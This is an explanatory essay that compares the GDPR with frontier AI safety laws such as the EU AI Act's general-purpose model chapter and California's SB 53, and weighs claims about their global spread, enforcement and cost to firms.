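# The GDPR as a model for regulating frontier AI, and why the comparison is disputed

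## What the GDPR and frontier AI safety laws regulate, and why people compare them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on the use of information about identifiable people. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to almost every organisation that keeps records on people in the EU, from banks to sports clubs. Frontier AI safety laws are newer and much narrower. They apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and address large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping human control. The two most relevant examples are the part of the EU's 2024 AI Act that covers general-purpose models and SB 53, a California statute passed in 2025.

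Lawyers, politicians and company staff often describe frontier AI safety laws as "like the GDPR", partly because there is little evidence yet of how the newer laws will work. The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of frontier models only in August 2026, while the GDPR has more than eight years of fines, court rulings and foreign imitations to study. But people use the comparison to make several different predictions, and the two kinds of law differ in what they protect, what they regulate and how many firms they bind.

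### The GDPR

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR* gives examples that include a name, a home address, an IP address, and a phone's location and advertising identifier. Details that identify nobody on their own are also personal data if someone can combine them to single out a person. A coded dataset remains personal data as long as someone can reverse the coding, and the GDPR stops applying only if the data is irreversibly anonymised. "Processing" means nearly anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting, consulting, sharing and erasing it, or shredding a file that contains names.

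Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the Commission's example, a brewery that hires a payroll company is the controller. The payroll company, which stores the staff records and acts on the brewery's instructions, is a processor and has fewer duties.

A controller needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR contains six:

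- the person's consent,
- a contract with the person,
- a legal obligation,
- the protection of someone's life,
- a public task, or
- a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh.

The brewery can use its workers' bank details because their contracts oblige it to pay them. It would need another basis, probably consent, to pass their addresses to an advertiser. The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as health data, with some exceptions. Even with a lawful basis, the controller must collect no more data than it needs, delete what it no longer needs and keep the rest secure.

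The GDPR also gives rights to the people whom the data describe. They can find out what an organisation holds on them and why, get a copy, have errors corrected, demand erasure in some cases and object to some uses. With some exceptions, they can also refuse to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. They can claim compensation if a breach of the law causes them financial loss or other harm, such as distress.

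A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the controller describes the planned use, whether it is necessary, the risks to the people concerned, and how those risks will be reduced. If personal data leaks, the controller has 72 hours to notify the authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk.

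Each EU country has an independent data protection authority that can issue warnings and reprimands, ban a use of data and impose fines. Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company's cross-border cases go to the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Article 83 caps fines for breaches of the basic principles or of individual rights at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For organisational failures, such as a missing impact assessment, the cap is 2% or €10 million.

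### Frontier AI safety laws

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring. At the next level, it allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, under conditions. It imposes light duties or none on most other systems.

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products. Its rules apply to the model itself, regardless of how people later use it, as the European Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

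The strictest duties in that chapter apply to a "model with systemic risk", one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is not capable enough to qualify, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

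The developer of such a model has four main duties:

- **Evaluation.** It must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- **Risk reduction.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incident reports.** It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
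- **Security.** It must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

Releasing the model as open source removes none of these duties. A developer can show that it meets them by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by proposing adequate means of its own. The duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

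Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the current text of the penalty clause. The European Union's July 2026 amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change that ceiling. Under both the AI Act and the GDPR's higher tier, the percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €4 billion under the GDPR and up to €3 billion under the AI Act.

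California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. The law relies mainly on disclosure and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *California's SB 53*.

### The two side by side

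| | GDPR | Frontier AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Protected interest | A person's rights, above all over their own data | Public safety |
| Regulated object | The handling of personal data | The capabilities of a model |
| Firms covered | Potentially millions, most of them small | A handful of developers |
| Who is harmed | The person whom the data describe | Possibly very many people, with no link to the developer |

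The GDPR and frontier AI safety laws regulate very different things. If a chatbot tells a stranger where someone lives, the GDPR applies because the address is personal data, whether the chatbot runs on a frontier model or a much weaker one. The GDPR does not apply when a chatbot walks a user through producing a dangerous pathogen, provided the instructions contain no personal data, but the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are meant to address exactly this kind of danger.

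A frontier developer operating in Europe usually has to comply with both laws, because the huge text collections used for training tend to include personal data. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied a proposal to clarify when developers may rely on legitimate interest as their lawful basis for such training. The GDPR therefore already regulates frontier AI companies, but it covers how they use personal data, not how dangerous their models are.

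The GDPR applies to far more firms than frontier AI safety laws do. Business statistics give an idea of its reach, though they are not a count of the firms it binds. In *Structural business statistics overview* (2025), Eurostat counted 33.1 million active enterprises in the EU in 2023, of which 99.8% were small or medium-sized. The 2024 figure was about 33.5 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (2025). These statistics leave out public bodies and companies abroad that sell to people in the EU, both of which the GDPR covers. A business with employees or individual customers can hardly avoid handling personal data, and small firms are exempt from only some of the rules. For example, firms with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping if they process personal data only occasionally and the data are not sensitive or risky.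 In November 2025, Commission staff were still discussing how to spare hairdressers, bakers and sports clubs from writing privacy notices.

For frontier AI, the European Commission wrote in 2025 that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk, and added that this could change. It put the cost of training a model at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list doesn't show how many frontier developers there are, because two of the Code's three chapters are for makers of any general-purpose model, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". A developer with a systemic-risk model also has the legal duties whether or not it signs.

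California deliberately limited SB 53 to a small group of developers. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among the legislature's aims.

The two kinds of law also address different harms. A typical GDPR case concerns something that has already happened to a particular person, such as a leaked medical record or an automated loan refusal, and that person can complain to an authority or go to court. Frontier laws mostly address dangers that have not yet happened and whose victims nobody can identify in advance. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models.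 SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Because the potential victims have no record to inspect or decision to contest, frontier laws depend mainly on developers' own testing and reports, and on authorities and whistleblowers who notice when something is missing.

### Rights-based law and product-safety law

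Lawyers often describe the contrast as one between two legal traditions. A rights-based law protects an entitlement that a person holds even where the danger is slight. For example, a shop needs a lawful basis to keep its customers' addresses even if the list is unlikely to cause harm. A product-safety law regulates what people put on the market. The maker has to test the product, document it and reduce its hazards, and the public benefits without having to do anything. Such laws are usually risk-based, meaning that the duties grow with the likely harm, so a pacemaker needs more testing than a kettle.

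The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Zooming in on AI #15* (2025), classes the AI Act as a product-safety law and the GDPR as a much broader law on fundamental rights. In one of its examples, a system that monitors road traffic without processing personal data falls outside the GDPR, but its developer must meet all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In another, the GDPR applies in full wherever a shop's chatbot handles customers' data, while the AI Act may require little more than telling people that they are talking to a machine.

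These labels simplify the laws. The European Commission calls the GDPR risk-based, which is partly accurate because the security measures and impact assessments it requires depend on how much danger a use of data creates. But risk mostly adjusts how much a controller has to do, and the basic principles and individual rights apply to low-risk data too.

The AI Act is a product safety law that also protects fundamental rights. Its ban on emotion recognition in workplaces has little to do with physical safety. People affected by some AI-assisted decisions can demand an explanation. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in *EU Digital Laws* (2026) that this is meant to complement the GDPR's own assessment. Jean-Marc Leclerc, IBM's director of EU affairs, told Bloomberg Government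 for *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025) that the Act is product safety, "but it's also fundamental rights".

The rules for frontier models contain some of this mixture. The Commission's account of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society, as well as to public health and safety. But the developer's duties are those of a manufacturer. It must test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure, and nobody outside gains a right to inspect or correct anything. The frontier chapter is therefore less like the GDPR than the AI Act as a whole is, and evidence about the wider Act, such as its rules on job-application software and credit scoring, does not necessarily apply to it. SB 53 is even less like the GDPR, since its definition of catastrophic risk is based on death, injury and property damage and does not mention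 privacy.

### Four claims behind "like the GDPR"

People who make the comparison can mean at least four things by it.

They may mean that the law will spread worldwide through the Brussels Effect, in which companies apply EU rules everywhere or other governments copy them. Leclerc came close to this view when he told Bloomberg Government that there was "a before and after GDPR, not just in Europe, but globally", and that it sets a precedent for companies that want to sell AI in the EU. His remark is mainly about how companies behave, and they could apply the AI Act worldwide without foreign parliaments copying it.

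A more hostile version is that the law will burden firms. EU officials most often associate this worry with Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The European Commission's staff cite his 2024 report on competitiveness for the view that the accumulation of rules has sometimes held Europe back. That view concerns EU regulation as a whole, so it is little evidence of what the duties on frontier models cost by themselves. Critics of SB 53 argue more directly that its requirements could burden developers and slow innovation, but analysts for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

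Others expect the law to be strict on paper and weakly enforced. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb, has long criticised data protection authorities for failing to act against large technology companies. Official complaints are milder and mostly about inconsistency. The Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR called for more consistent interpretation and enforcement across the EU, and data protection authorities have agreed that this is needed. National authorities' lists of the activities that require an impact assessment do not fully match, for example. Inconsistent enforcement is a different problem from weak enforcement, because one authority may be strict while another does very little, and a company's treatment then depends on where it has its European base.

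The claim most favourable to the comparison is that companies can reuse their GDPR compliance methods. Keith Enright, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn and formerly Google's chief privacy officer, told Bloomberg Government that the skills companies built for the GDPR gave them many of the tools they needed for later laws, and would do the same for the AI Act over time. Alesya Nasimova, head of privacy at the financial technology company Brex, suggested merging the assessments under the two laws wherever they overlap. But she also pointed out that a company that has never had to build a GDPR programme starts from nothing.

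The claim about reuse also looks much weaker for the technical half of frontier compliance than for the administrative half, where it looks sound. Enright was talking about the AI Act in general, where the overlap lies in things like documentation, data governance and risk assessment. A privacy team knows how to run a documented assessment and report a breach on a deadline, but it has no ready method for finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

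The comparison can hold for one of these claims and fail for another, so each needs its own evidence. A&O Shearman's lawyers, for example, accept the comparison on methods but not on spread. They advise clients to reuse their GDPR work on transparency and governance, but in the same article they observe that countries around the world have copied the GDPR while the AI Act has inspired few similar laws.

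The number of firms covered matters much more for the claim about burden than for the claim about enforcement. A law that binds only a handful of developers spares small businesses the work of complying, but an authority can fail to supervise even a few companies. A weakly enforced law can also still be expensive, because cautious companies pay for lawyers and complete their assessments whether or not they are inspected. Less cautious competitors may save the money and go unpunished.

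## The spread abroad of the GDPR and of frontier AI laws

In 2019 Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the European Commission, both called for a GDPR for AI. The GDPR had already changed how companies outside Europe handled data, and some EU policymakers hoped that a law on AI would set a worldwide standard too. Siegmann and Anderljung examined that hope in detail in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They noted in passing that the comparison with the GDPR might be politically motivated, because it made the EU's plans for AI look more impressive.

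### Why a firm applies one country's rule everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the Brussels Effect in a 2012 paper and later in a book. She calls it de facto when companies spread EU rules and de jure when governments do.

The de facto form depends on two decisions a company makes when the EU passes a strict rule. It first decides whether to keep selling in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's work into five conditions that make a single worldwide version more likely.

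**Market size.** A large market is expensive to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the company might withdraw ChatGPT from the EU because of the AI Act, but he dropped the threat within the same week (Almada and Radu, 2024, *The Brussels Side-Effect*). The larger the EU is relative to a company's other markets, the less the company gains from making a separate version for them. Only a multinational can extend EU rules to customers abroad, since a firm that sells only at home has none.

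**Strictness.** If another country already demands more than the EU does, compliance with EU law changes nothing there.

Officials need **regulatory capacity**, meaning the expertise to write rules that companies can follow at a reasonable cost and the means to punish companies that ignore them.

**Stable demand.** Compliance can raise a product's price or remove features. If European customers then stop buying, the EU market shrinks and a company has more reason to leave it. If customers elsewhere dislike the compliant version, the company has a reason to sell them a different one.

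The cost of offering two versions of a product depends mostly on how early in production they have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call this divergence forking. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla responded with a software update that reduced what its Autopilot could do in Europe, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. This cost little because the fork came late. A rule about training data could cost an AI developer more, because it could force the developer to collect different data and train a second model.

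Governments may copy EU law because they think it a good blueprint, or because the EU promotes it in treaty negotiations and standards bodies. Multinationals that already comply may lobby for the same rule at home, so that local rivals bear the same costs. However, Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU scheme, on environmental management, that had spread this way. The EU can also reward countries that follow its rules, or make trade harder for those that do not.

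### Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung analysed the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels Effect were likely for parts of the law. They expected companies to apply the rules on high-risk systems worldwide for products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, because those markets are more regional. They expected bans to apply mostly within Europe, since a company can stop selling a forbidden product there and still sell it elsewhere. They expected a worldwide effect for the large models on which other companies build products if compliance required fundamental changes to the model.

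They thought the Chinese government was much more likely to copy EU rules than the US federal government, because China had borrowed from EU law many times before. They considered it plausible that some US states would follow the EU, notably California. They also mentioned a possible "California Effect", in which Californian AI rules would shape federal ones.

Siegmann and Anderljung accepted that the GDPR resembles AI regulation in some ways. Both apply to the same large technology companies and to consumer products, and AI systems are often trained on personal data. They still doubted that the GDPR's success was strong evidence that AI rules would also spread.

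The first is that companies collect and organise data near the start of production, so two sets of data rules can mean two versions of everything that follows. Most of the cost of compliance is also fixed, so a company that has paid it for Europe can apply the same rules elsewhere fairly cheaply.

The second is the GDPR's reach. The law protects people physically in the EU even when the company serving them is elsewhere, so a foreign website has to comply unless it keeps them out.

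The third is the adequacy decision, a formal finding by the European Commission that another country protects personal data well enough. Companies can then send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. The Commission reviews these decisions every four years, so a country that weakens its law risks losing its adequacy status. By 2022 it had approved 14 jurisdictions, including Argentina, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A country that passes a GDPR-style law can therefore make it easier for its own companies to receive data from the EU. The proposed AI Act contained no equivalent.

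The argument about reach is the weakest of the three when applied to the AI Act, which the EU eventually passed, because the Act also covers foreign developers that sell in the EU and foreign systems whose output people use there. The adequacy argument is much stronger. It concerns what a government gains by copying the EU's law, and a government doesn't gain this just because its companies must comply in Europe.

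### A worked example of the cost of two versions

The argument about forking is easier to judge with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a company has 20 million users in the EU and 80 million elsewhere. It will follow an EU rule everywhere if

*compliance cost abroad + revenue lost abroad < cost of a second version.*

A new EU rule obliges the company to record each user's consent and to delete data on request. After building this system for Europeans, the company can extend it to everyone else for €0.10 per user per year, or €8 million a year in total. It would also lose €10 million a year in advertising revenue, because some users abroad would refuse consent. Running a second data pipeline for the rest of the world, with its own storage and engineers, would cost €30 million a year. Following the rule everywhere is cheaper, at €18 million a year, so the company does that.

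The answer changes if personal data is more valuable. If following the rule abroad would lose the company €25 million in advertising, following it everywhere would cost €33 million, and a second pipeline would be cheaper. An early fork therefore makes worldwide compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Siegmann and Anderljung give a real exception, in which WhatsApp announced a compulsory privacy update in January 2021 and introduced some of its most criticised parts only outside Europe.

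Now suppose that an EU law requires the company to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in the EU, and that the test takes three months. The company plans to offer the same model everywhere, so it needs to run the test only once. If the model would earn €60 million a month outside the EU, delaying its release worldwide would cost €180 million, while blocking only European users until the test is over might cost €1 million. The company therefore releases the model outside the EU first, and users there get the same model as Europeans, but before anyone knows the test results.

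The effect of a testing rule outside the EU also depends on how the company fixes a danger that the test reveals. If a filter on the model's answers is enough, the company can switch it on for Europeans only, much as Tesla did with its software. If the company has to retrain the model, it will probably offer the safer version to everyone, because maintaining two models is expensive. The spread of a testing rule is therefore harder to predict than that of a data rule. Developers also have reasons unrelated to EU law to test before a worldwide launch, including their own safety policies.

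### How far the GDPR spread

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, counted 145 countries with comprehensive privacy laws by 2021. Many of these laws are older than the GDPR, so counting them all would overstate its influence. Some drew on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, or on a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU.

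In 2012, Greenleaf tried to separate these influences by examining 33 privacy laws from outside Europe for ten features that were in the 1995 directive but not in earlier international agreements. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of them, so EU law was already an important model before the GDPR. The best evidence for the influence of the GDPR itself comes from 2019 and 2020, when 13 countries passed new privacy laws and 13 others updated theirs, almost all influenced by it. California and Virginia also passed privacy laws with many similarities to the GDPR.

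The evidence on companies is more mixed. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, and similar demands reached Australian software firms with no European customers. But many websites treat Europeans differently from everyone else. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared what visitors from different countries encountered on 525 popular sites. Visitors from Germany and Spain triggered about half as many connections to tracking companies as visitors from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country, and many others showed one mainly in the EU. The researchers call this a "Brussels shield", meaning that the law protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

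This finding weakens the argument from early forking. Websites can evidently vary their tracking by country at an acceptable cost, even though tracking collects data. The GDPR has influenced foreign parliaments more clearly than it has changed what companies do for foreign customers.

### The few copies of the AI Act

Far fewer countries have copied the AI Act than the GDPR. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, found few imitators in a survey of other countries' plans. Peru had passed two laws that resembled the EU's, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar frameworks but not finished them. Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law, but it adopts most single-market rules under a treaty with the EU, so this was not really voluntary. Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore had chosen lighter approaches.

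South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but does not require the EU's heavy checks before a product goes on sale. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000.

Colorado came closer to the EU's approach and then retreated. Its 2024 AI law required risk and impact assessments, but in May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a replacement that dropped those requirements, according to *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, an opinion newsletter by lockestep1776 that favours a single national law. The federal government had opposed the original law, so its repeal doesn't show that legislators would have abandoned the approach on their own.

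Bologa reports several explanations for the lack of imitators, including the Act's complexity, its up-front costs and many governments' view that AI brings more benefits than risks. The lack of an adequacy incentive is another plausible reason. The record cannot show which matters most, but South Korea dropped the expensive parts, which fits the cost explanation.

Timing also makes the comparison unfair to the AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, whereas the GDPR built on an EU directive that other countries had been copying since the 1990s. Even so, the GDPR inspired many new and updated laws within about two and a half years of taking effect, and the AI Act has had no comparable influence over a similar period.

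Some companies outside Europe appear to pay attention to the EU AI Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But a company that sells in Europe has good reason to mention the Act even if it follows the rules only there.

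*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still use the GDPR's terms, while only Mistral, a French developer, explicitly referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is good evidence of the GDPR's influence, but weaker evidence that the AI Act lacks influence, because a company is unlikely to describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities in a privacy policy.

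### California, New York and Illinois

Frontier AI laws have spread faster within the United States than the AI Act has spread abroad. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois because all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

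According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws use the same computing threshold, the same revenue threshold for large developers and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The main duties also match those in SB 53, including a report on each new model before deployment.

New York is the clearest case of one government copying another. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose definitions, duties and penalties differed from those in California's bill, SB 53. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature amend it, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line with SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes this as a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital.

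Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The three laws differ mainly as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
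| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (sources disagree) |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, including an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine gives Illinois's reporting deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, gives 15 days. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

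Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three. The GW Regulatory Studies Center likewise expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, and compares this with how global companies treated the GDPR. The states' reporting deadlines show how this could happen. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline, because a regulator will already have the same facts.

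These are still predictions, because in December 2026 only California's law is in effect and nobody has yet seen how a developer handles all three. The mechanism also looks different from the one behind the Brussels Effect. A published framework or an audit covers the whole company and costs about the same however many states require it. That makes worldwide compliance cheap, but it also lets a company follow the rule worldwide without changing the model it sells abroad.

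The states' approach may also reach federal law, as Siegmann and Anderljung's "California Effect" would suggest. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its rules on frontier models closely follow the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also override other state laws, so if it passed, the states' approach would spread nationally but the states would have less power to regulate.

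### Whether the states borrowed from the EU

The state laws resemble the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS compared nine documents, including the Code's safety chapter, six state bills and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned Congress in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that many state governments were importing "European-style technocratic regulatory policies". His complaint was about state AI regulation in general, and it fits a law like Colorado's original AI law better than SB 53, whose history is mostly Californian.

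SB 53's history began with SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, and they reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out their recommendations. Wiener proposed the bill's new transparency rules in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), the same month the EU published the final Code.

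The content of the laws is also evidence against simple copying. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which EU legislators never considered. The states' computing threshold comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in 2023, and the EU's negotiators used that order as a benchmark. The states also left out the Code's broader concerns, such as large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. A legislature copying the EU would probably have kept at least some of these.

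Yet the laws did not arise independently either. CSIS argues that the European and American rules evolved together, with many of the same people involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing one of the groups that wrote the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was a vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the California experts' report. The same few AI companies lobbied in Europe and the United States, and some of the same civil society groups took part in both places.

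The companies' own practices are another shared source. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 puts into law what major developers already claimed to do. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento could therefore arrive at similar rules by starting from the same corporate safety policies.

CSIS's account is more convincing than either extreme, though a list of shared participants cannot show how much each side took from the other. CSIS allows that EU policy may have had some influence, but the evidence does not support the claim that frontier AI rules spread from Europe the way privacy rules did.

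*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), by the political scientist Ben Crum, offers a theory that fits this pattern better. Governments facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions and selectively copy what seems to work, so no single government sets the standard. Crum thinks this is more likely for AI than for privacy, because privacy law could build on long experience with familiar harms, whereas many of the risks of AI are uncertain. He also doubts that a few large firms will dominate AI as they dominate much of the internet, and without that dominance the Brussels Effect would be weaker. This doubt applies less to frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

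### Engler's case for a limited effect

Alex Engler made the best-known case for modest expectations in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings in 2022. He accepted that the AI Act would influence other countries, but used three groups of rules to argue that its effect on companies would vary with how each AI system is built and sold.

Engler expected EU rules to have a clear worldwide effect on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and industrial machines, because manufacturers save money by running one production line. However, he did not think the EU would set these rules alone, because foreign companies and governments take part in the standards bodies that write the technical details.

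For AI that affects people's access to jobs, education or credit, he distinguished international platforms from local software. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to follow EU rules for only some of them. A company that builds separate hiring tools for different employers can follow the EU's rules in Europe and skip the expensive parts elsewhere. For chatbots, he expected most websites to tell all visitors that they were talking to a machine, because the notice costs almost nothing. Apps might show the notice only in Europe, since companies often make different versions for different countries.

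The best reply is that Engler was analysing a bill without rules for frontier models, which are more like LinkedIn than a local hiring tool. A developer trains one at great expense and offers it to customers around the world, a point Almada and Radu make about general-purpose models. Even large developers might find a separate European version too expensive, and smaller firms that build on someone else's model usually cannot make one. Almada and Radu also note that developers have little room to avoid the rules on systemic risk.

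This reply shows that Engler's conclusion may not hold for frontier models, but his method still applies. He asked which part of a system each rule affects, and the answer varies by duty. If EU law leads a developer to retrain its model, customers everywhere will probably get the retrained version. But the effects of reporting incidents to the AI Office, or of delaying a launch, can be limited to Europe.

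### Almada and Radu's side effect

While Engler and most other writers ask how far the AI Act will spread, Almada and Radu ask whether its spread would be good by the EU's own standards. They agree that a limited Brussels Effect is likely, especially for high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk, but argue that it would also export the Act's weaknesses.

The argument starts from the EU's lack of a general power to pass laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU therefore based most of the AI Act on its power to regulate the single market and wrote it as a product-safety law. Such a law suits hazards that engineers can test for, but is much less suited to protecting values such as democracy, the rule of law and human dignity, which are hard to turn into technical requirements.

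Almada and Radu describe two ways this could do harm abroad. Companies and the public may assume that a system that meets the EU's strict-sounding standards must respect people's rights, and developers may neglect whatever the standards leave out. Governments with little technical expertise may copy the Act along with its gaps. Almada and Radu also worried about the Council of Europe, which was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The EU was pressing for a text compatible with the AI Act, which could have weakened an alternative based more directly on rights.

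Almada and Radu themselves provide part of the best reply when they acknowledge that other countries do not share the EU's legal limits. Those countries can copy the product-safety rules and add individual rights, as a Brazilian bill proposed to do. Many also have GDPR-style privacy laws that already give people some of the rights the AI Act lacks. According to Bologa, Switzerland went further: it rejected the AI Act's approach and chose to adjust its existing laws to the Council of Europe's treaty instead.

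The second danger looks smaller since 2024 because so few governments have copied the Act. The three American states passed frontier laws that focus on physical and economic catastrophe and give the public no new rights, but for their own reasons. The lack of individual rights in a product-safety approach also matters less for a risk such as help with biological weapons, because testing the model protects potential victims better than a right to inspect their data would.

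The first danger could arise without any foreign parliament passing a law. A developer could advertise its compliance with EU rules to customers anywhere, and they might take it as proof that the model is fair or respects their privacy, even though the developer's safety tests mainly covered other things.

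## The GDPR's cost to firms and whether frontier developers face the same

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the GDPR as a warning. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he then said that smaller firms face "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of massive fines under the GDPR, and that some had found it easiest to block EU users. He gave no figures. His remark about the GDPR concerned small firms, which frontier AI laws mostly don't cover, but he also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents.

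In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech given a year after his report on competitiveness, Draghi (2025) described "radical simplification" of the GDPR as one of the clearest demands of European companies, and he evidently agreed. He criticised both the law and the rules that member states add to it. He said that uncertainty about using public web data to train AI was slowing deployment in Europe, and that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones.

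Draghi was much milder about the rules for general-purpose models. He said that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities", and he asked for a pause only in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. He had been more critical in his 2024 report, where he complained that the Act put extra requirements on models above a computing threshold that some leading models already exceeded. Patrick Collison's *Draghi on Europe* reproduces the passage. Draghi also wants regulators to judge models by "demonstrated risks", which is hard to reconcile with laws that require developers to look for dangers before anyone has been hurt.

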